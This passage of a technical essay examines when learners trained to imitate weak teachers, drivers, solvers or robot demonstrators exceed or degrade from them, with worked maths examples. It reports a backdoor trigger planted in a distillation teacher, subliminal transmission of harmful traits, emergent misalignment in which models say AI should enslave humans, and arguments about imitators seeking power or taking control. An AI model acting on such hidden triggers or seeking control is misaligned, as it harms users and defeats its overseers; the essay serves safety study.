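The gains are less reliable when the test data differ from the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that learners rarely use as much of their ability in such cases. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict which answers people find more helpful or less harmful, training them on one collection of human judgments and testing them on others. One learner recovered 1,537% of the gap on harmlessness judgments from its training collection, but scored 0.39 percentage points below its teacher on those from another. The 1,537% figure is possible only if correct labels were hardly better than the teacher's, so the measure means little there. Le and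 colleagues improved results by keeping the learner's internal representations close to their pre-trained state, but the gains still varied. One learner trained this way beat its teacher by 0.33 points on familiar data and by 4.69 on one new dataset, but did 2.61 points worse on another.

### Why the gain can equal the disagreement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A small regression example shows why. A driver goes down four streets, each wider than the last by the same amount. The company has a target speed for each street, and the score is the average squared difference from the target, so lower is better. The learner trains only on the driver's speeds. It can represent only speeds that rise in equal steps from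 one street to the next, and it chooses the closest fit to the driver's speeds.

| Street | Target (km/h) | Driver | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 | 29 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 43 |

The driver's average squared error is 100 and the learner's is 30. The average squared difference between driver and learner is 70, which equals the learner's improvement over the driver.

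To see that this is no accident, write w for the teacher's speeds, s for the learner's and f for the target. Let d be the average squared difference between two lists of speeds, and let ⟨x, y⟩ be the average product of two lists. Expanding the square gives

d(w, f) = d(w, s) + d(s, f) + 2⟨w − s, s − f⟩

We need to show that the last term can't be negative. Suppose the learner moved a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. Its difference from the teacher would become

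d(w, s) + 2t⟨w − s, s − f⟩ + t² d(s, f)

But s is already the closest fit to the teacher, so this can't be smaller than d(w, s). Subtracting d(w, s), dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨w − s, s − f⟩ ≥ 0. The expansion then becomes

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(w, s)

So the learner's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between learner and teacher. When the learner can represent every straight line, as here, the product term is zero and the learner's error equals that difference.

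The proof assumes that the learner finds the best fit and can represent the target and every function between that fit and the target. The second condition holds when developers train only the last layer of a network and that layer can represent the target. Charikar and colleagues also give a version, with extra error terms, for a learner that can only approximate the target and sees limited data. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the condition about the functions in between but adds another error term.

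If the learner can't represent the target, disagreement may be a bad sign. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for learners that fit the closest point in a linear space:

gain = teacher's error in what the learner can't represent − the learner's error if it had perfect labels

They then construct two worlds in which the same teacher gives the same labels and the learner ends up giving the same answers. The disagreement is 1 in both. In one world the learner gains 3, because the teacher was badly wrong about a feature that the learner can't represent. In the other it loses 1, because the teacher was right about that feature and the learner dropped it. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, but a few correct labels can, if they are available.

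### Simulations that beat their solver

One case from physics involves no pre-training. Engineers simulate heat or flowing water with solvers, programs that advance the state of a system in small time steps. Accurate solvers are slow, so people often train a neural network, called an emulator, to imitate a solver. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) trained emulators only on the output of crude solvers and compared both with a much more accurate reference. They divided the emulator's error by the solver's, so a ratio below 1 means that the emulator is more accurate than the solver it learned from.

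They prove that this can happen for three standard equations, including the one for how heat spreads. We can work through an example with the usual formulas for that equation. Temperature along a rod forms ripples that should shrink in every time step, short ones faster than long ones. The crude solver shrinks the short ripples too slowly. The emulator moves the temperature at each grid point a fixed fraction of the way towards the average of its two neighbours. That fraction is the emulator's only adjustable number, and the emulator trains only on ripples six grid points long.

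| Length of ripple | Correct height after one step | Solver | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| 6 points (training) | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 points | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 points | 1% | 33% | −33% |

The emulator copies the solver exactly on the training ripple, including the solver's error. But with only one adjustable number, it can't also copy how that error grows as ripples get shorter. Its simple rule happens to be much more accurate than the solver on ripples four points long, but it is less accurate on long ripples and turns the shortest ones upside down.

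Larger networks showed similar effects. Koehler and Thuerey trained one on the smooth opening frames of a simulated wave, before it steepened into a shock. For a certain number of steps, the network moved the shock more accurately than the solver did. In another experiment, nearly every type of network was at first no more accurate than its solver but became more accurate after a few steps, because its errors built up more slowly. Koehler and Thuerey stress that these results depend on the equation, the type of network and how bad the solver is.

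If engineers grade an emulator against the solver that trained it, they count every improvement on the solver as an error. In physics they can fix this by grading against a finer solver, which checks the whole result and not just one number. Driving has no equivalent standard that covers everything a careful driver does.

### Mistakes and precautions look alike

The driver in the regression example slowed to 15 km/h on the second street. The driver may have been looking for a house number, in which case the learner was right to ignore the slowdown, or there may be a school on that street. The records, the score and the proof are the same in both cases. If there is a school, the learner passes it at 29 km/h, with 3.7 times the driver's kinetic energy, while the company sees the average error fall from 100 to 30.

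The driver never passed the school at 29 km/h, so the driver's record puts no limit on the harm. The theorem by Charikar and colleagues doesn't help, because it measures distance from the company's target, which leaves out the children. If we instead took the driver's own speeds as the target, the learner would be 70 worse than its teacher.

More knowledge could also protect the precaution. A learner that can see the school, and has read that people slow down near schools, could easily explain the driver's behaviour and would probably keep it. Whether a learner keeps a precaution depends on whether it sees the precaution as a rule or a mistake. Capable models know many of the reasons for human caution, so they may keep more precautions than a straight-line fit does. But this knowledge doesn't protect a precaution that people follow without knowing why, or that was never written down.

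When the teacher is itself a model, a developer can at least calculate the likelihood ratio on each question. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 5% and the learner gives it 95%, the ratio is 19. The ratio is largest where the learner confidently disagrees with a confident teacher, which is also where the learner can improve on the teacher the most. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues introduced should increase these ratios.

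Some researchers have directly studied whether desirable traits carry over from a weak teacher to a strong learner. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), fairness and robustness carried over markedly better when the researchers trained both models for those properties, but privacy did not carry over. The researchers had to name each property before training for it, which by definition nobody has done for hidden loss. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains the learner only on labels that a second network rates as likely to be correct. That should remove many mistakes, but the second network learns from examples of correct and incorrect labels, so it would also discard a precaution that counts as incorrect.

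*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises a more worrying possibility. Training often has to trade one aim against another, such as helpfulness against harmlessness. The learner might sacrifice one aim in cases that it understands but its teacher doesn't, so the teacher can't notice.

### Copying an imperfect teacher too closely

Keeping the learner as close as possible to its teacher can also be risky, because the teacher may itself be an imperfect copy of what we want. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* with a chain of three language models. The first, the oracle, stood for the ideal. The second, the teacher, learned from the oracle, and the third, the learner, learned from the teacher. Because the ideal was a model too, the researchers could measure how far the learner was from both the oracle and the teacher.

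In one experiment, the learner trained for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's news summaries. Its distance from the teacher kept shrinking, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking, after reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a reward. They measured both distances on whole answers in a validation test, so the learner was not just repeating its training examples.

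The hacking didn't arise in the first one to three passes, and it went away when the teacher or the learner wrote fresh answers for every pass. More varied prompts also made it milder when the number of answers was fixed. A developer without an oracle can watch the learner's distance from the teacher, which stopped falling along its usual curve when the hacking began. Even a perfect copy keeps its teacher's errors, so *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) recommends testing the teacher separately.

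Measured agreement between learner and teacher can be misleading when the learner writes the text and the teacher grades each next word. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes learners that start repeating themselves. After enough repetitions, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the two agree. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured KL divergence by a factor of 63, although the reasoning was no better.

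Conversely, a learner can succeed while agreeing less with its teacher. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the most successful learner chose the same words as its teacher 57% of the time, compared with 63% to 78% for the other learners. It also used about three times as much teacher text as they did, so the disagreement may not explain its success.

Neither agreement nor a good safety score shows that hidden loss is low. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants a secret trigger in the teacher and includes it in some training prompts. The learner becomes better at refusing ordinary harmful requests but does harm when a prompt contains the trigger. The attack requires deliberate sabotage, so it isn't evidence that teachers that nobody has tampered with pass on such triggers.

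### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher may also pass on traits that don't appear in its records, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, they told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except digits, spaces and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

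Harmful traits also passed from teacher to learner. The researchers made a teacher misbehave by training it to write insecure code, then had it produce number lists, from which they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A learner trained on these lists gave harmful answers to innocent questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for learners with well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic test, the same teacher solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad intent and discarded the other 56%. The learner still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, and some of these answers recommended murder.

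The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and learner came from different base models, so the numbers don't contain a message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a small change Δ to the weights turned the starting network into the teacher, and let J describe how the network's outputs on the training data respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the learner's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the learner's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

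Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the learner moves towards the teacher as a whole, or at worst sideways, whatever the data are about. The theorem covers only a single small step, and only when the learner and teacher start from the same network.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile in practice. LoRA is an efficient way to fine-tune a model by adding a small correction to its weights, and the rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. In the open models they studied, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They couldn't check the OpenAI models behind the original paper's main results, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA also doesn't seem to explain another result by Cloud and colleagues, in which a small image network learned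 to recognise digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random images.

The effect also depended heavily on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the learner trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf 98% of the time when given the same instruction, but less than 1% of the time when the instruction called it Qwen. An untrained model named the wolf 9% of the time. This sensitivity makes accidental transmission less likely, but it also makes a transmitted trait easy to miss, since a safety test with different instructions would not have detected it.

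Subliminal learning weakens one advantage of filtering, which is that developers can inspect the records before training. The mathematics solutions were correct and looked harmless. A learner that imitated them exactly would still satisfy the likelihood-ratio bound on mathematics problems, but the harmful answers were to other questions, for which there were no records.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow lessons

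Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

The insecure code alone doesn't explain the bad behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher on the same code, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and its learners remained well behaved. A plausible explanation is that the model uses what it has learned about people to generalise from the kind of author the records suggest. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes it for a class is not. The same use of prior knowledge lets a strong learner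 infer what a weak teacher's answers were meant to do and do it better. Here it would lead the learner to take on the other traits of a malicious author.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied the internal activity of such models. Fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which fits the idea of one general change instead of many separate ones. The activity before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would later get bad answers, so some of the damage may be foreseeable, at least on questions that someone thinks to ask. But when the researchers varied the training schedule for one narrow task, they found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

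## Running the copy faster, longer and in new situations

A learner can also outdo its teacher without making better decisions. A self-driving van that drives exactly like the people it learned from, but runs day and night, delivers more parcels than any of them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source, so superhuman performance from imitation typically comes from doing what people do faster and more reliably. They also considered running many copies of a model of expert reasoning, and hoped that if the expert's reasoning served the user well, the improved model's would too.

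A copy doesn't tire, but it may still reproduce the tired driving of the people it learned from. Suppose the drivers injure one cyclist in 30,000 encounters in the first half of a shift and one in 15,000 in the second half. An exact copy without the time as an input injures one in 20,000 at all hours, because it copies the driving from both halves. If the time is an input, the company can always set it to early in the shift. The rate then falls to one in 30,000, provided that tiredness, not evening traffic, explains the difference.

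### Robots that outpace their teachers

The clearest evidence on speed comes from robots. People often teach robots by steering them remotely, and *VOLT* (2026) explains that people do this slowly and cautiously to avoid mistakes. They are also slow because steering is difficult. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *DemoSpeedup* that even people with over 100 hours of practice couldn't steer a robot as fluently as they use their own hands, partly because they can't feel what it touches.

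The simplest way to speed up a clone is to play its actions faster. When Guo and colleagues did this in 11 simulated tasks, one type of clone became 1.7 times as fast, but its success rate fell from 77% to 69%. They then trained a new clone on demonstrations they had sped up, mainly in the parts where people's actions varied a lot, which they took as a sign that precision mattered less. The new clone was 2.1 times as fast as the original and succeeded 82% of the time, perhaps because it had fewer decisions to make per task.

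Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, give a mechanical reason why speeding up fails. A robot's controller can move the arm only so far in each time step. Merging several recorded commands into one makes a demonstration faster, but the merged command may require more movement than the arm can make. In a simulated task with a can, the original clone succeeded 92% of the time. Clones trained on demonstrations sped up 1.5, 2 and 3 times succeeded 87%, 60% and 1% of the time, as the share of impossible commands rose from 30% to 60% to 72%. Merging commands only within the arm's limit made the demonstrations just 1.25 times as fast, but the clone succeeded 96% of the time. Speeding up the most varied parts of the demonstrations worked badly in this task, because people were already moving fast there.

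Real robots show similar trade-offs. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, combined a more precise controller with a rule that slows the robot for delicate steps. They compared it with simply playing a clone's actions faster, in ten attempts at each task:

| Task | SAIL's speed relative to the demonstrations | SAIL's successes | Successes with simple speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 2.5 times | 10 | 9 |
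| Packing chicken | 2.3 times | 9 | 4 |
| Plating fruit | 2.7 times | 8 | 6 |
| Wiping a board | 3.3 times | 7 | 9 |
| Serving with two arms | 2.4 times | 7 | 4 |
| Stacking cups | 1.8 times | 4 | 1 |
| Folding cloth | 2.2 times | 3 | 1 |

The fast robots grasped two cups at once, knocked cups over and dropped fruit. Speed may not explain all the failures, since both systems in the comparison were fast.

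Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, later stacked cups much more reliably with a different robot. They trained a network on how fast people move along a given path, then retimed all the demonstrations to match the pace of the faster people. Their robot stacked three cups in 3.5 seconds, compared with 6.0 for an ordinary clone. Both succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, while a clone trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in nine. Changing only the controller also raised the ordinary clone's success at folding a towel from 4 of 30 attempts to 29.

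### Faster actions can do different harm

If the records contain only positions, a clone at double speed may choose every action exactly as often as its teacher. The likelihood ratio is then 1, but the bound on hidden loss also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. An arm moving 1.7 times as fast hits a person with about three times the kinetic energy. In one simulated task that Arachchige and colleagues studied, the extra momentum could throw a can out of the robot's workspace.

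We could instead count speed as part of the action, but then any speed no teacher used lies outside the teachers' support. Moon and colleagues note that their method can't exceed the paces its demonstrators have shown. This limit gives some protection, but many of their fast demonstrators moved a gripper by hand. A person who bumps into a colleague feels it and stops, and a robot copying that person's speed may not.

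Another problem is that the method drops a demonstrator's pauses, except to the extent that the faster demonstrators also tend to slow down at that point. This removes hesitation, but it could also remove the pause when a careful driver looks behind the van before reversing.

### A career's worth of errors in a day

Now suppose that the copy matches the teacher perfectly, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and works at the teacher's pace, but that many instances of it run at once. A clerk who handles 100 cases a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years handles a million cases. If one case in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the clerk averages one such error every four years, or ten in a career. Copies that together handle a million cases a day average ten such errors a day.

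Whether this is worse depends on what the system replaces. If it replaces 10,000 clerks who together made ten errors a day, the number of errors stays the same. But if it handles cases that no clerk would have handled, because the service has become so cheap, its errors are additional. The harm per case is still the same as with a clerk, so someone who thought a clerk's work was worth the risk might accept the system's work too.

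But people also have less time to correct a mistake. Suppose they take a week to notice that something is wrong and stop the work. In that week the clerk handles 500 more cases and will probably make no further error, while the system handles seven million and makes about 70 errors.

The teacher's record also becomes less informative. If a clerk gets through a whole career without a certain kind of disaster, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below three in a million per case. That means at most about three disasters in another clerk's career, but at most about three a day for the system. A situation that comes up once in ten million cases reaches only about one clerk in ten during their career, but the system faces it about every ten days. The unprecedented events in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues would therefore also happen sooner.

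### Copies that make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new road sign. About ten will take a wrong turn, and more than 50 practically never will. If the drivers are instead 1,000 copies of one model that share a single 1% chance of misreading it, usually none will take a wrong turn, but at one new sign in 100, all 1,000 will. The average is ten wrong turns per sign in both cases, but only the copies can make enough of them at once to block a whole town.

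Shared mistakes also weaken double-checking. If two clerks each overlook one problem in 1,000 and their lapses are independent, both will overlook the same problem only once in a million. If two copies of a model are each as reliable as a clerk but overlook exactly the same problems, the pair misses one in 1,000. The likelihood-ratio bound therefore has to cover the joint behaviour of all the copies, because a ratio of 1 for each copy doesn't ensure a ratio of 1 for the group.

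Real clerks share some misconceptions, so the difference is smaller in practice. Sampling at temperature 1 also helps, because the random lapses the model has copied from people then occur at different times in different copies, but it doesn't help with anything the model has learned wrongly, since every copy has the same weights.

### How small mistakes compound

So far we have assumed a perfect copy. A real copy makes small mistakes of its own, and they can lead it into situations its teacher never entered. If the drivers always keep half a metre from the kerb, the records contain no examples of steering back from ten centimetres. A van that drifts that far is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further still.

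Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, recount the classical result, which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the teacher visits, and every step after the first error may be a loss. The chance of having erred by step t is at most tε, so over a task of H steps the expected number of lost steps is at most

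ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2

If ε is one in 10,000, a learner loses up to half a step on average in a task of 100 steps and up to 50 steps in a task of 1,000, so making the task ten times as long raises the maximum loss about 100 times. A learner that recovered from each mistake at once would lose only a tenth of a step in the longer task. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that the worst cases are those where the learner doesn't know how to recover. If it knows how the world responds to its actions, the loss grows only as H to the power 1.5.

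Li and colleagues found signs that recovery matters in practice. They briefly changed a simulated robot's speed and measured how far it strayed from its path. Its success rate hardly changed until the deviation reached 4 to 9 centimetres, then dropped to between 15% and 40% and stayed there however far the robot strayed. This is consistent with a learner that has a fixed chance of recovering once it leaves familiar situations.

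### When the loss grows only in proportion to length

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra prove a much better bound for a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the highest total a run can earn. The run length H doesn't appear in the bound. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the bound grows in proportion to H, not to its square. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R.

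The proof works because the usual logarithmic loss, added up over a run, measures how well the learner predicts the whole run. Enough recorded runs therefore limit the chance that the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in a run. If that chance is p for a run of H steps, the error rate per step is about p/H, and the classical bound then gives a shortfall proportional to H. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

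The theorem also requires that the teacher be among the policies the learner can represent, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise |Π| grows with length. Human teachers also vary what they do, and Foster, Block and Misra show that for such teachers the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the length. It grows only in proportion to length if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount. One swerve can end a journey, so driving doesn't meet that condition.

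Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can again grow with the length H when the learner can't represent its teacher. The squared Hellinger distance between learner and teacher can be about H times that of the best model available, up to the maximum possible distance. A learner may be unable to represent its teacher because its model is too small, or because the teacher saw something the learner can't see. A method that avoids the problem exists in theory but is computationally impractical.

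Imitation can go even more wrong when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple, smooth copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the system would settle down if left alone. An error of one millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen because two different systems can produce nearly the same demonstrations, yet corrections that steady one destabilise the other. In the paper's simulation, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth, and so can more complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time.

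These bounds also apply to hidden loss, because they hold for any total within the stated range. But they limit the *difference* from the teacher, not the ratio. If the worst run is a fatal crash, a shortfall of up to 1.4% of R allows the copy to crash in 1.4% of runs, even if the drivers crash in only one in a million.

### Which demonstrations are hard to copy

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) investigated why robot clones often fail when trained on human demonstrations but do well when trained on those from simple programs. They suspected three features of human behaviour: people keep to a narrow range of paths, follow plans that aren't visible in the current situation, and solve the same task in different ways. They wrote programs that imitate these features and can produce unlimited demonstrations in simulation.

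On two tasks, clones that chose each action afresh almost always failed, even with unlimited data, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Choosing more often may give errors more chances to build up, or it may keep the clone from sticking to a plan. When the researchers had the demonstrator replan at every step, so that there were no hidden plans to follow, the gap shrank but didn't close, so both explanations may be partly right. Showing the clone its recent history, which should reveal the plan, lowered its training error but could make it perform worse.

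Committing to a plan reduces safety because the learner cannot respond to anything new until the plan ends. In these simulations, 25 actions last half a second. A van at 30 km/h would travel about four metres in that time.

Training measurements were also a poor guide to behaviour. Park and Levine gave clones the same information but multiplied some inputs by 10 or 0.1. The clones' errors on recorded data were almost identical, yet their success rates differed greatly. A better predictor of success was how far a clone's actions differed from the demonstrator's in the situations the clone itself reached. The demonstrators were programs, so results with human data may differ.

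### Close copying over a whole career

Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction relies on an advanced learner copying people well. The copy must be extremely accurate to limit the probability of every possible course of events over a million acts. If no act is more than one part in a million likelier under the learner than under the teacher, no course of events is more than 2.7 times as likely. At one part in 100,000, the limit is already 22,000 times. Nobody could verify such precision by counting, because even for an act that the teacher takes half the time, estimating the probability to one part in a million would take about a trillion observations.

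Limiting harms that add up from act to act doesn't require this precision, as long as the copy stays in familiar situations. The company can also reduce these harms by resetting the copy often. Suppose the learner has a one-in-a-million chance of error per act and never recovers until someone resets it. In one unbroken run of a million acts, it spends an average of about 368,000 acts off course. If the vans return to the depot every 100 acts and each trip starts from a normal situation, the average falls to about 50. Some effects persist after a reset, though. For example, a customer who has stopped trusting the company will still distrust it the next day.

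Ordinary records are too short to apply the theorem by Foster, Block and Misra to a long run, because the theorem requires recorded runs as long as the run it covers. Thousands of recorded shifts support a claim about one shift but not about an unbroken career, which would require thousands of recorded careers. The alternative is to check the copy by asking its teachers what they would have done in the situations it reaches. But if the copy acts a million times a day, a teacher who reviews 100 of those acts sees only one in 10,000.

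## Copying how the teacher plans and learns

A learner might copy how its teachers work things out as well as what they do. Suppose a company keeps every driver's records from the first day on the job, and new drivers get quicker each week because they remember which streets were blocked and try others. A sequence model trained on whole careers could learn to improve in the same way, even in a town none of the drivers had seen, and could keep improving for longer than any driver stayed in the job. Likewise, a learner that copies a person who plans three moves ahead might plan ten ahead if given more time to think.

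The likelihood-ratio bound is hard to apply to a learner that copies how its teachers plan and learn. Such a learner may respond to every history exactly as its teachers would, which gives a ratio of 1, and still reach histories that no teacher ever had.

### Records of an agent improving

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to copy how agents learn. They trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch on many different tasks and recorded each agent's observations, actions and rewards. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each agent's next action from its history over several attempts. Because the agents improved over time, the transformer had to account for that improvement to predict their actions accurately. The researchers then froze the model's weights and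 gave it new tasks. While it worked on them, only the record of its own recent attempts changed.

In a task called Dark Room, the model moves around a 9 × 9 grid looking for a square it can't see. It gets 20 steps per attempt and earns a reward only on that square. Other tasks involve an invisible key and an invisible door, a hidden platform in a simulated pool, and ten slot machines.

The model improved from one attempt to the next in every task, while a similar model trained only on expert play mostly didn't. In the task with the key and the door, the first model became nearly perfect, although its training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements. When given a record of another agent's mediocre play in Dark Room, the first model improved to near-optimal play, while the model trained on experts stayed near the level of the record. The first model needed a memory of two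 to four attempts to learn this well.

The model learned faster than its teachers, the original algorithms. The teachers ended up performing slightly better, though they needed a separate network for every task.

Much of the extra speed came from how the researchers prepared the records. In the grid tasks, 100 copies of an agent explored at once and pooled what they learned. If each made 1,000 attempts, the algorithm used 100,000 in total, but a model that copies a single agent's record could improve as much in 1,000. In another experiment, which had only one agent, the researchers kept every tenth attempt, much like speeding up the demonstrations for the robots. The agent in the records therefore seemed to improve ten times as fast as it really had, and the model again learned faster than its teacher.

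### Did the model learn how to learn?

A forum post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, argues that a much simpler rule would explain the results. The 81 versions of Dark Room differ only in where the rewarded square is, so a model can do well by returning to wherever an earlier attempt earned a reward, and wandering if none did. The rule would also explain why copying experts failed. Experts always find the square, so their records contain no examples of what to do when the reward doesn't come. The post's author would be more impressed if a model trained on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

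The slot machines were a slightly harder test. Most rewards came from odd-numbered machines during training and from even-numbered ones in the test. The model still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it hadn't just memorised where rewards tend to be. But the simple rule of returning to a machine that has paid out would work here too.

Laskin and colleagues trained their agents until they stopped improving, so the records already contained play about as good as the algorithm could achieve. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more informative experiment. Researchers would cut off the records while the agents were still improving, then see whether the copy surpasses the best play it was shown, as the agents would have done with more training.

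In a discussion of Byrnes's argument, one commenter pointed to OmniRL, a later system trained by imitation on randomly generated tasks. It could learn standard test tasks it had never seen, but it didn't outperform good reinforcement learners trained directly on those tasks. Another commenter trained a small network on 50-step records of an algorithm for playing slot machines, and reported that the network kept learning up to step 100. This shows a copied learning process running past the end of its records, but it is an easy case because the algorithm does much the same thing at every step.

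*Universal AI as Imitation* describes another way a learner can go wrong when it tries to work out the consequences of its actions from someone else's records. Suppose drivers reverse without looking only when a colleague is guiding them, and the records don't mention the colleague. Reversing without looking then appears safe, because no accident followed it. A learner that only copies the drivers would reverse without looking about as often as they do, but with nobody guiding it. A learner that also plans would do worse, because it would conclude that looking wastes time and stop looking altogether. It needs to know what happens when it *chooses* to reverse without looking, but the records show only what happened when drivers had a good reason to.

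### A planner without the human limits

People plan, so a network that copies them well probably contains a planner. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that training might get this planner slightly wrong. For example, a person may plan only a limited way ahead and settle for a good enough result, while the network learns to plan without either limit. Such a planner might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Krueger is unsure how much this matters. Small errors in copying a person may be fairly harmless, and developers might be able to choose networks that can't plan in this way.

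In their paper on existential safety, Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of the argument, in which "achieve this in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would", so a network biased towards simple explanations learns the first. They reply that the network's explanation has to fit all its data. People sometimes work extremely hard, agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, but nobody has ever taken over the world to improve one. A model that acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few would be more complicated than one that acts like a person throughout. And if a small correction would turn the wrong explanation into the right one, training will tend to make that correction.

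Relevant data can settle such a question quickly. Suppose a description of the unlimited planner is 10 bits shorter than that of the human planner, so it starts out 1,024 times as credible. Suppose also that drivers can spend ten minutes tidying the depot to save a minute on every later day. That is worthwhile to someone who plans for years, but not to someone who plans only for the current week. If the drivers never tidy up, and an unlimited planner would leave the mess only 10% of the time, each untidy day makes the human planner ten times as credible relative to the unlimited one. After four such days, the human planner is nearly ten times as credible as the unlimited one.

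But data can't separate two planners that differ only in situations no driver has faced. The drivers may not think beyond the week, or they may think further ahead but not care about small savings. The two kinds would behave very differently if they could save the company a million hours, and the records contain no such opportunity. A learner with ordinary human abilities would rarely get one either, though one that exceeds its teachers might. Its behaviour would then depend on which explanation the network happened to learn, as Krueger feared. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strong for copies at the human level but weaker for copies above it.

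### Planning as a part of prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, pointed out in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter argue that this would be dangerous only if the planning part found that taking control of humanity best served its ends, and then took control.

They object that predicting people requires only planning the way people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. They also object that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If the possible actions are emails and bank transfers, the plan is a list of unsent emails and transfers. To act on the world directly, the routine would have to treat the computer's own memory as the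 thing it controls, and predicting people gives it no reason to.

The point about plans and actions holds however good the planner is, as long as the rest of the network uses the plan only to predict. But people usually carry out their plans. If a learner with an email account copies a person who would send the emails, it will send them. Safety then depends on that person's goals and scruples, and on how well the learner copied them.

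The point about lazy planning is weaker for a learner that exceeds its teachers. A copy that avoids its teachers' occasional lapses, or has a hundred times as long to think, plans better than they do. It may still have their goals, but Barnett's objection applies here too, because some of the teachers' restraint may have come only from a lack of opportunity.

In a related argument from 2008, Yudkowsky said that a system must decide what to think about to predict well, and that the part that decides might seek control over the world's resources to predict even better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have a very simple model of what its decisions do, in which they affect the current computation and have never visibly affected anything else before the prediction was finished. Their answer holds for training on fixed records, however good the predictor becomes. It is less clear that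 it holds for a system that runs commands partway through its reasoning and reads the results, because its choice of what to think about then does change things outside the computation, and the system sees the effects.

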